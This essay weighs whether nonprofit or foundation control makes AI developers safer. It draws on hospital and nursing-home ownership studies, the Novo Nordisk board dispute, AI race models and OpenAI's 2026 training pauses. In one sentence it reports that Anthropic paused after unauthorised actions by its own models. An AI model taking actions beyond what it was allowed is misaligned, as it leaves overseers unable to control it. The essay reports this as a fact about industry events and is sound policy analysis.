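Health care offers far more cases to compare than AI does, because nonprofit and for-profit owners run thousands of hospitals and nursing homes, often in the same places. Patients do slightly worse on average under for-profit owners, and thinner staffing seems to be one reason. Foundations also control some large companies in northern Europe. These companies are closer in structure to OpenAI than hospitals are, but research on them mostly covers their profits and how long they stay in business, not harm to the public.

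### Death rates in hospitals

In 2002, Canadian researchers pooled 15 American studies of about 38 million patients admitted to hospitals between 1982 and 1995. They found that adults in private for-profit hospitals were 2% more likely to die than similar adults in private nonprofit ones, with a margin of error from 0.3% to 3.8%. If 100 of every 1,000 patients died at a nonprofit hospital, 102 would die at a for-profit one. A separate study of newborns found a difference of nearly 10%.

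These patients were not randomly assigned to hospitals, so one kind of hospital may have treated sicker people. The studies adjusted for age and illness but relied on administrative records, which describe illness crudely. A modest error in the adjustment could create or hide a 2% difference. Of the 14 studies of adults, six found significantly fewer deaths at nonprofits and one found significantly fewer at for-profits.

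A newer study, *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026), found a bigger gap. It compared 143 for-profit and 798 nonprofit hospitals in ten states, using about 1.2 million admissions under Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. After adjustment, surgical patients at for-profit hospitals were 0.48 percentage points more likely to die within 30 days, and medical patients were 1.13 points more likely. In the study's survey of 17,368 nurses, 71% at for-profit hospitals said their staffing was unsafe, against 54% at nonprofits. Differences in staffing accounted for 40–45% of the gap in deaths. The for-profit hospitals were better able to afford more nurses, since their average operating margin was 6.9%, while the nonprofits on average lost money.

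The data come from a single year, so they cannot show whether for-profit owners cut staff or bought hospitals that were already short-staffed. Exhausted nurses may also judge the same staffing more harshly than rested nurses would.

Some recent results, however, favor for-profit hospitals. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that 6.26% of American heart-attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals, compared with 6.53% at nonprofits. These rates are unadjusted, and patients treated at for-profits were more likely to be readmitted within 30 days.

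A gap between nonprofit and for-profit owners can also disappear when researchers adjust for more factors. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* covers 400,040 American dialysis patients. After the usual adjustments for age, race, sex and time on dialysis, patients at nonprofit clinics were hospitalized 4% less often. The difference fell to zero after further adjustment for region, how long the clinic had been under the same owner, and whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. This second comparison covered only 276,680 of the patients, so it may have its own biases.

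### Hospitals that change owners

A hospital that changes owner keeps its building, its town and many of its staff, so researchers can compare it with its own past. Costs and death rates also change over time at hospitals that keep their owners, so researchers usually subtract the change at those hospitals from the change at those that changed owner.

In 2014, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit with hospitals of similar size and teaching status in the same areas, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 at the others, so conversion apparently added 1.8 points. Death rates, quality of care and the proportion of poor patients barely changed. However, the study used only Medicare data and had no reliable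 measure of charity care, which a for-profit owner has the most reason to cut.

Earlier conversions seem to have been more dangerous. *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (2002) found that deaths rose one to two years after a hospital became for-profit, while staffing fell and profits rose markedly. Quality declined much less after that. Joynt and colleagues note that most data on conversions came from the 1990s, before national programmes and consumer groups began monitoring hospitals closely. Nobody has established that monitoring explains the difference, but if it does, an owner's motives matter most when outsiders cannot measure quality. Outsiders still have few good measures of how safe an AI developer is, so the older result is more relevant here.

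Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because owners often sell when things are going badly. *Skilled Nursing Facility Changes in Ownership and Short-Stay Medicare Patient Outcomes* found that nursing homes with lower staffing ratings and more empty beds were the most likely to change owners. Care at such a home might have worsened even without a sale, or improved because the buyer brought money.

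*Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (2024) avoids this problem by using changes in state law. Some states made it harder to turn a nonprofit hospital into a for-profit one, often by requiring the approval of the attorney general or a health agency. Because one hospital's troubles do not determine when its state passes such a law, Herpfer, Lin and Maturana could use the laws to isolate conversions that went ahead or failed for reasons unrelated to the hospital's condition.

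Their data cover 5,064 hospitals between 1991 and 2019, of which 509 became for-profit. Conversion led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms, treat fewer patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and provide less social work. They performed more of the profitable kinds of surgery, and patients became less satisfied. Emergency visits rose at nearby nonprofits, which suggests that conversion shifted some of the burden to them. Yet the converted hospitals' overall profits did not improve, because they paid more tax and received less public support.

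The method measures the effect only on hospitals whose conversion depended on the law, and about a quarter of the converted hospitals had belonged to governments, not private nonprofits.

Herpfer and colleagues also found that many of the services hospitals cut after converting were ones they had needed to provide to keep their tax exemption. So the nonprofit directors may have been no more generous than other directors, and may have kept those services only because the exemption depended on them. OpenAI's restructuring agreements also impose external rules, but an official can count emergency visits much more easily than they can judge decisions about safety.

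*The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examines 258 government hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018. It estimates that by the end of the period, privatization was causing about 920 additional deaths a year and saving local governments $694 million a year, or roughly $750,000 per additional death. An earlier version, which compares these hospitals with public hospitals that were never privatized, reports that revenue per patient rose by about 6% and the number of Medicaid patients fell by nearly 15%. This is strong evidence that an owner's goals affect care. But private operators can be nonprofits too, so the study measures the effect of ending government control, and no frontier AI developer has ever been under government control.

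### Nursing homes and stronger profit motives

Nursing-home residents are often too ill to judge their care or move elsewhere, and economists expect nonprofits to do best in such situations. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, by Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), several of whom had worked on the 2002 hospital review, covers 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. In 40 of the studies, every significant difference favoured nonprofits, while in three, all favoured for-profits. The rest had mixed results or found no difference.

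Nonprofit nursing homes had 11% more or better-qualified staff than for-profit homes. They provided about 25 more minutes of staff time per resident per day, and their residents were less likely to have pressure ulcers, by about 0.6 percentage points. The differences in the use of physical restraints and in violations found by inspectors could have been due to chance. Most of the studies were American, and none was a randomised trial. Their results varied far more than chance would explain, and the researchers could not find out why.

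More recent Australian data are consistent with this. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* found that residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher risk of death in cities and a 17% higher risk in the nearest country areas, after adjusting for age, sex and other illnesses. Emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays did not differ significantly, although much worse care would probably have increased them. Differences between the residents could explain some of the gap in deaths.

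The strength of the profit motive matters as well as its presence. Private-equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients at about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of these homes. A before-and-after comparison found that deaths rose by about 2% at the homes they bought.

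Nursing homes began admitting healthier patients after private-equity firms bought them, which would hide some of the harm. People tend to choose the nearest home, so the researchers compared patients who went to a private-equity home because it was nearby with similar patients who lived closer to another home. In this comparison, deaths rose by 11%. Nursing assistants' hours per patient fell by 3%, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. Quality fell most in homes with more debt and other liabilities.

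All of these homes were for-profit before and after the sale, so the study does not compare them with nonprofits. Buyers also chose which homes to acquire, and the results may not apply to homes they passed over. Applied Radiology's *Study Links Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions to Higher Emergency Department Mortality* (2025) reports a similar pattern in research on 49 hospitals and more than a million emergency visits, where deaths among Medicare patients rose after private-equity firms took over. The researchers suspect staffing cuts, but they also have difficulty ruling out that the buyers picked unusual hospitals.

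This suggests that an assessment of an AI developer should consider how much pressure its investors can apply, as well as whether a nonprofit controls it. OpenAI's investors in 2024 could turn their shares into debt if the company failed to restructure. That sort of pressure was associated with worse care in nursing homes.

Official ratings can miss all of this. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* followed 429 American home health agencies that had changed owners. Three years after the change, their star ratings had risen by almost half a star. The improvement appeared in measures that the agencies reported themselves, while their patients went to hospital as often as before. The study is weak evidence about nonprofits, because only 60 of the agencies had gone from nonprofit or government ownership to for-profit, but it gives stronger reason for caution about judging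 AI developers by the safety reports they write.

### Companies that foundations own

In Denmark, a founder who has no suitable heir or wants to keep the business together can give a controlling stake to a foundation. The foundation has no owners, and its charter usually tells it to preserve the company. Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk are the best-known Danish cases, and Germany's Bosch and Switzerland's Rolex have similar owners.

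Foundation-owned companies seem to do fine, although standard economic theory predicts that they will do badly because nobody on the foundation's board gets richer when the company is well run. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* reports a talk by Steen Thomsen, a Copenhagen economist who has studied these companies for decades. Using 318 companies between 2000 and 2020, Thomsen compared listed companies under foundations with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries, and found that the foundation-owned ones were more profitable.

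Foundation-owned companies also behave more cautiously. Using Danish data, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, found that they borrow less, replace their managers less often, and score higher on an index of long-term finance, investment and employment. They also survive longer, and Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* reports a fivefold difference.

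That figure probably overstates what foundations achieve, because founders tend to give away companies that have already succeeded. Suppose 10% of companies fail in each of their first ten years and 2% a year after that. The average company then lasts about 24 years, but those that survive the first ten years last 60 on average. If founders donated only those companies, foundation-owned companies would last two and a half times as long as the average company even if the foundations had no effect. The same bias could raise the figures for profitability.

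Long horizons are still worth considering, because safety work costs money now and prevents losses later. If managers discount the future at a yearly rate *d*, a dollar *t* years away counts as 1/(1 + *d*)ᵗ dollars today. Thomsen and colleagues cite evidence that American managers use rates about twice their companies' cost of capital. Suppose a safety measure costs $30 million and would prevent $100 million of losses in ten years. Managers using a rate of 8% would value those losses at $46 million today and buy the measure, but at 16% they would value them at only $23 million and reject it.

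Patience matters less when the danger is near. If the losses would come in two years, they count as $86 million at a discount rate of 8% and $74 million at 16%, so both kinds of manager would pay to avoid them. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years therefore have less reason to value a patient owner. They need an owner that counts harm to outsiders, which neither calculation includes.

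### How close should the foundation be to the company?

Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, who proposed the theory of contract failure, studied how foundations supervise their companies. They measured "managerial distance", roughly how separate the foundation's board is from the running of the company. Their sample was 121 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, according to Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012).

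Hansmann and Thomsen, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, found that companies with greater managerial distance from their foundations performed better financially. They think this distance makes foundation directors "virtual owners", who see information and choices much as outside investors would. Poor performance may also reduce the distance, since a foundation has more reason to get involved when its company is in trouble.

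OpenAI has very little managerial distance, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Hansmann and Thomsen's research doesn't quite support critics who want more separation. They measured financial performance, and in their account distance helps because it makes directors think more like profit-seeking owners. A more distant OpenAI Foundation might question management harder and still care mainly about the value of its shares. For safety, its directors would need both distance from the managers and regular information about risk that an investor might never request.

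### Novo Nordisk in October 2025

Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is a good test of whether a nonprofit owner always slows a company down. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds just over a quarter of the company's shares and more than 70% of the votes, according to Parameter. The OpenAI Foundation also holds a minority of OpenAI's shares but controls its board.

Novo had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by more than 40% that year. It replaced its chief executive in August, and the foundation then demanded a new board. Helge Lund, the chairman, said his board had wanted to add a few people and keep some continuity, whereas the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration" (B2B News' *Leadership shakeup hits Novo Nordisk amid foundation dispute* (2025)). On 21 October the company announced that Lund and six other directors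 would leave. Deccan Herald lists five who would stay, four of whom represented employees.

The foundation wanted the company to change faster. Fortune's *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* reports that the foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo, said the company's board had perhaps been "too slow in recognizing the significance of the market changes in the United States". He proposed to chair that board himself while remaining chairman of the foundation, BioSpace reports. He gave up a third post, as chairman of the foundation's investment company, Novo Holdings (Novo Holdings, 2025). At OpenAI, Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and the company's board.

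So a nonprofit can overrule a company's board because the company is moving too slowly. Because the foundation held a large stake, it had the same reason as any other big shareholder to worry about a falling share price. The OpenAI Foundation would also have that reason if OpenAI fell behind a competitor.

The foundation succeeded where OpenAI's directors failed in 2023, but it had an easier task. It had a replacement chairman ready, and it supported the new chief executive's restructuring plan instead of trying to remove him. Staff had no popular leader to defend. The dispute was also not about safety. Novo cannot sell a new drug until regulators approve it, so an impatient owner can hurry the restructuring and marketing but cannot skip the clinical trials. AI developers in the United States don't need that kind of approval before they release a model.

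### Which findings bear on AI

The health-care studies measure harm, but nonprofit hospitals have no shareholders, and their nurses do not own stock that rises when the hospital cuts corners. Foundation-owned companies have outside shareholders, as OpenAI does, but the studies of them measure profits, debt and survival, and a company can do well on all three while endangering the public. The closest comparison with OpenAI would be a study of how much harm foundation-owned companies do, but no study here measures that.

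| Finding | Does it bear on AI? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For-profit owners provide thinner staffing and fewer unprofitable services | Yes | Safety research is also expensive and hard for customers to see |
| Stronger profit motives go with worse care | Yes | Investors' power over AI developers also varies |
| Self-reported ratings improve without fewer hospital visits | Yes | Developers write most of their own safety reports |
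| Deaths are 2% higher at for-profit hospitals | The direction, perhaps; the size, no | The number depends on patients, nurses and inspectors |
| Foundation-owned companies borrow less and live longer | Very little | Frontier developers need huge amounts of outside capital |
| Distance from the foundation goes with higher profits | Partly | It concerns supervision, but not safety |
| A foundation can force a company to move faster | Yes | The OpenAI Foundation has a similar stake and similar power |

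The need for outside capital is the biggest obstacle to applying the Danish results to OpenAI. A brewery owned by a foundation that dislikes debt can grow slowly out of its own profits. OpenAI still spends more than it earns, so it has to keep investors willing to fund it, whatever its owner's time horizon.

Hospitals also get constant feedback because they treat thousands of patients a year, so researchers can count deaths and regulators can act if they rise. The worst AI accidents might happen once or never, so an AI developer's board could be careless for years without a bad result that leads it to change. The owner's motives therefore matter more, but a careless nonprofit is also harder to detect.

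The conversion studies are more useful for judging the plan OpenAI abandoned in 2025, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, than its present structure. They suggest that the company would have kept doing whatever earned money and gradually cut work that mainly benefited outsiders. But the hospitals in those studies had no investors before they converted. OpenAI had been taking investors' money for six years by 2025, so some of that change may already have happened under the nonprofit.

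## Whether one careful developer lowers the overall risk

OpenAI could behave perfectly and still fail at its mission of benefiting humanity if another company built a disastrous AI system. Its caution could contribute to that failure if slowing down let a more reckless company develop powerful AI first.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Choosing a lower s therefore makes a team more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

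The choice depends on how much a team minds losing, which is called enmity (e) in the model. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and the team doesn't care who succeeds when e is 0.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* equally careful teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance when

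s × e/µ = 1/*n*, or s = µ/(e*n*).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With µ and e both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a race between two teams and 0.2 in a race among five. Teams choose less safety in the larger race because each expects to lose four times in five, and so gives up little by taking risks.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

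| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every column of the table, a disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams grows. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, but this requires a larger µ than any in the table. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

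Knowing where teams stand in the race also adds danger, because a team that learns it is behind takes risks to catch up, and a leader that learns a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. People seem to behave this way too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. A careful developer that slows down may therefore find it harder to stay careful.

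Nonprofit control could matter by lowering a developer's e. A charity that wants AGI to go well should have an e near 0, while investors who would lose their money if a rival won should have an e near 1. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but their model can also be solved for two teams that differ. When µ is still 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, a team with an e of 0 chooses complete safety against a rival with an e of 1. The rival can then win while taking less risk, so it chooses a safety level of 0.82, compared with 0.5 if both teams had an e of 1. The rival wins two-thirds of the races, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%.

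So the careful team usually loses, but the world is still much safer. This depends on the other team knowing that its opponent is careful and judging the danger correctly. A company that thinks disaster is impossible would not respond to weaker competition by taking more precautions.

### Firms that can react to each other

Teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, but the two profit-seeking firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, both race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader will pause even while its rival catches up.

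Firms might therefore slow down without a nonprofit if they thought the danger was great enough, but they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else, as a nonprofit's directors are supposed to do.

Their result on information is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. Real developers can respond to each other within weeks, so this model is probably the better guide to whether they should share information. The 2013 model is still a reason to worry about a leader who discovers that a rival is close behind.

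### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two developers are equally likely to be first, and only the first one's AI can cause a disaster. The first developer's risk is 10% and its rival's is *r*. The total risk, in percent, is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5*r* = 5 + 0.5*r*.

The first developer now slows down. This cuts its own risk to 4% and its chance of being first to 30%. If the rival changes nothing, the total becomes

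0.3 × 4 + 0.7*r* = 1.2 + 0.7*r*.

The new total is lower only if 0.2*r* is less than 3.8, so *r* must be below 19%. A developer that slows down alone therefore lowers the total risk even if its rival is somewhat more dangerous, but raises it once the rival is nearly twice as dangerous.

Now let the rival copy the caution. It cuts its risk by the same proportion, to 0.4*r*, and the race is even again:

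0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.4*r* = 2 + 0.2*r*.

This is lower than the original total whatever *r* is.

| Rival's original risk | Neither slows down | Only the first slows down | Both slow down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 8.2% | 4% |
| 19% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 20% | 22.2% | 8% |

If the rival's risk is 30%, a developer that slows down alone raises the total risk by 2.2 percentage points, but if the rival copies it, the total falls by 12 points. Slowing down therefore lowers the expected risk if the developer thinks the rival is more than about 15% likely to copy it.

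It matters just as much how far the delay reduces the first developer's chance of being first. If the same precautions reduced that chance only to 45%, slowing down alone would lower the overall risk as long as the rival's risk was below 64%. A short pause is much easier to defend than dropping out because it reduces the developer's chance of being first by less.

### Does restraint hand the lead to someone worse?

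Developers often make this argument themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that employees of the leading companies who want a slowdown say competition stops any one company from slowing down alone, and that American companies also fear losing the lead to China. Dario Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

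The argument about China is a weak objection to short pauses. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, while leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay could therefore cost a company its lead over another American developer, but probably not over a Chinese one. Anyone who objects to such a delay would have to believe that the American rival is much more dangerous than the company that delays. Nobody can measure these risks well, and every company has an interest in thinking its competitors are more reckless.

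*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe when any developer, not only the winner, can cause one. In its scenario, three companies each put half their computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule makes all three cut that research almost to nothing, the chance falls to 6%. If only one company does so, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve.

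An 18-percentage-point fall in the chance of catastrophe would be a major achievement for one company, though Gan treats it as a weak result for acting alone. The numbers are illustrative, and the 75% comes from another group's scenario. In Gan's model, rivals can speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize for winning is small compared with what each company keeps whether or not it wins.

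Supporters of restraint also think it changes what other companies do. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. This is a believable way for norms to spread, though the evidence is Amodei's own account. thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that a company could set a good example from second place.

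One developer's restraint may also win support for safety laws. In September 2026, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules and announced the company's support for four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). But Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities, not to any company's example.

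The effect on staff may be the most dependable benefit, because it doesn't require a rival to do anything. Suppose the first developer in the example would lose its most cautious researchers if it refused to slow down, raising its own risk from 10% to 14%. Slowing down would then be the better choice against any rival with a risk below 29%, instead of 19%.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter goes much further than a pause, because it commits OpenAI to stop competing with a careful rival and help it succeed. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but its example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years.

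OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful project could be right even though it would give another developer the lead. If OpenAI's risk were 10% and an equally advanced rival's were 6%, the overall risk would be 8%, the average of the two. It would fall to 6% if OpenAI stopped, and perhaps further, because the rival would no longer need to hurry. But if the rival's risk were 30%, stopping would raise the overall risk from 20% to 30%, so it makes sense that the promise covers only careful projects.

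Directors who answer to investors could hardly keep a promise to stop work and assist a competitor. Stopping would destroy most of the company's value, and assisting would give the competitor much of what was left. Even directors of a public benefit corporation, who must balance profit and mission, would struggle to justify giving up the whole business. A founder with most of the votes could pick willing directors, but other shareholders might sue, and the founder would be giving up a fortune. A nonprofit's directors owe investors nothing, and they can count another developer's safe success as success for their own mission.

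The restructuring made the promise harder to keep. OpenAI Group's directors may disregard investors' interests only on safety and security issues, and OpenAI has not said whether a decision to stop competing would count as one. The Foundation also has far more to lose than it did in 2018. If its stake is worth $275 billion and stopping would cut OpenAI's value by 80%, the Foundation would lose $220 billion that it could have given to charity. A director could sincerely conclude that giving that money away would do more good than stopping.

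To keep the promise, OpenAI would also have to admit that it is behind and that its competitor is trustworthy. The old board's brief merger talks with Anthropic in 2023 came closest to this, but they took place during a fight over who ran OpenAI. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, which has yet to appear, to confirm the commitment and explain how the company has prepared for it.

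### Did rivals follow OpenAI's pauses?

OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 and again in September. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable. Sam Altman hoped the practice would spread and invited other developers to build on it.

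Anthropic is the only OpenAI rival known to have slowed down. The pause it disclosed in early September followed unauthorised actions by its own models, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic was imitating OpenAI. In November it said it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, but Anthropic may still not have been following OpenAI, because he had called for a slower pace before OpenAI's September pause and both companies had just been through the same alarming summer.

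Outsiders cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company released new models in September and November. It still argues that there was some delay, because Anthropic also mentioned one in its share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

Google does not seem to have slowed down. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes news, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases are weak evidence about Google's safety work, since OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models. But Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced a pause like OpenAI's.

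### OpenAI's case for shared standards

OpenAI now argues that developers need common rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level of capability. At the first level, the test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

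Developers would need a way to measure these levels. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, together with other tests. OpenAI published its own scores even though they help competitors judge its progress. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this kind of openness makes mutual restraint easier.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a common limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that models predict text in small pieces called tokens, and that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 100 units. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.71, so the second looks much more advanced. Measuring error per character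 would remove most of this problem.

A harder problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress.

Developers already have one agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Gan explains that it asks each company for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Companies without a nonprofit would then have a committee similar to OpenAI's safety committee, though the accord does not require companies to let the committee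 halt a release. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit speed.

OpenAI has selfish reasons to want its rivals bound by the same rules, since its pauses have already set it back and California is suing it over its safety practices. The proposal would still make a careful developer more useful. If an enforced standard kept every developer's risk below 19%, the first developer in the example could slow down alone without raising the overall risk.
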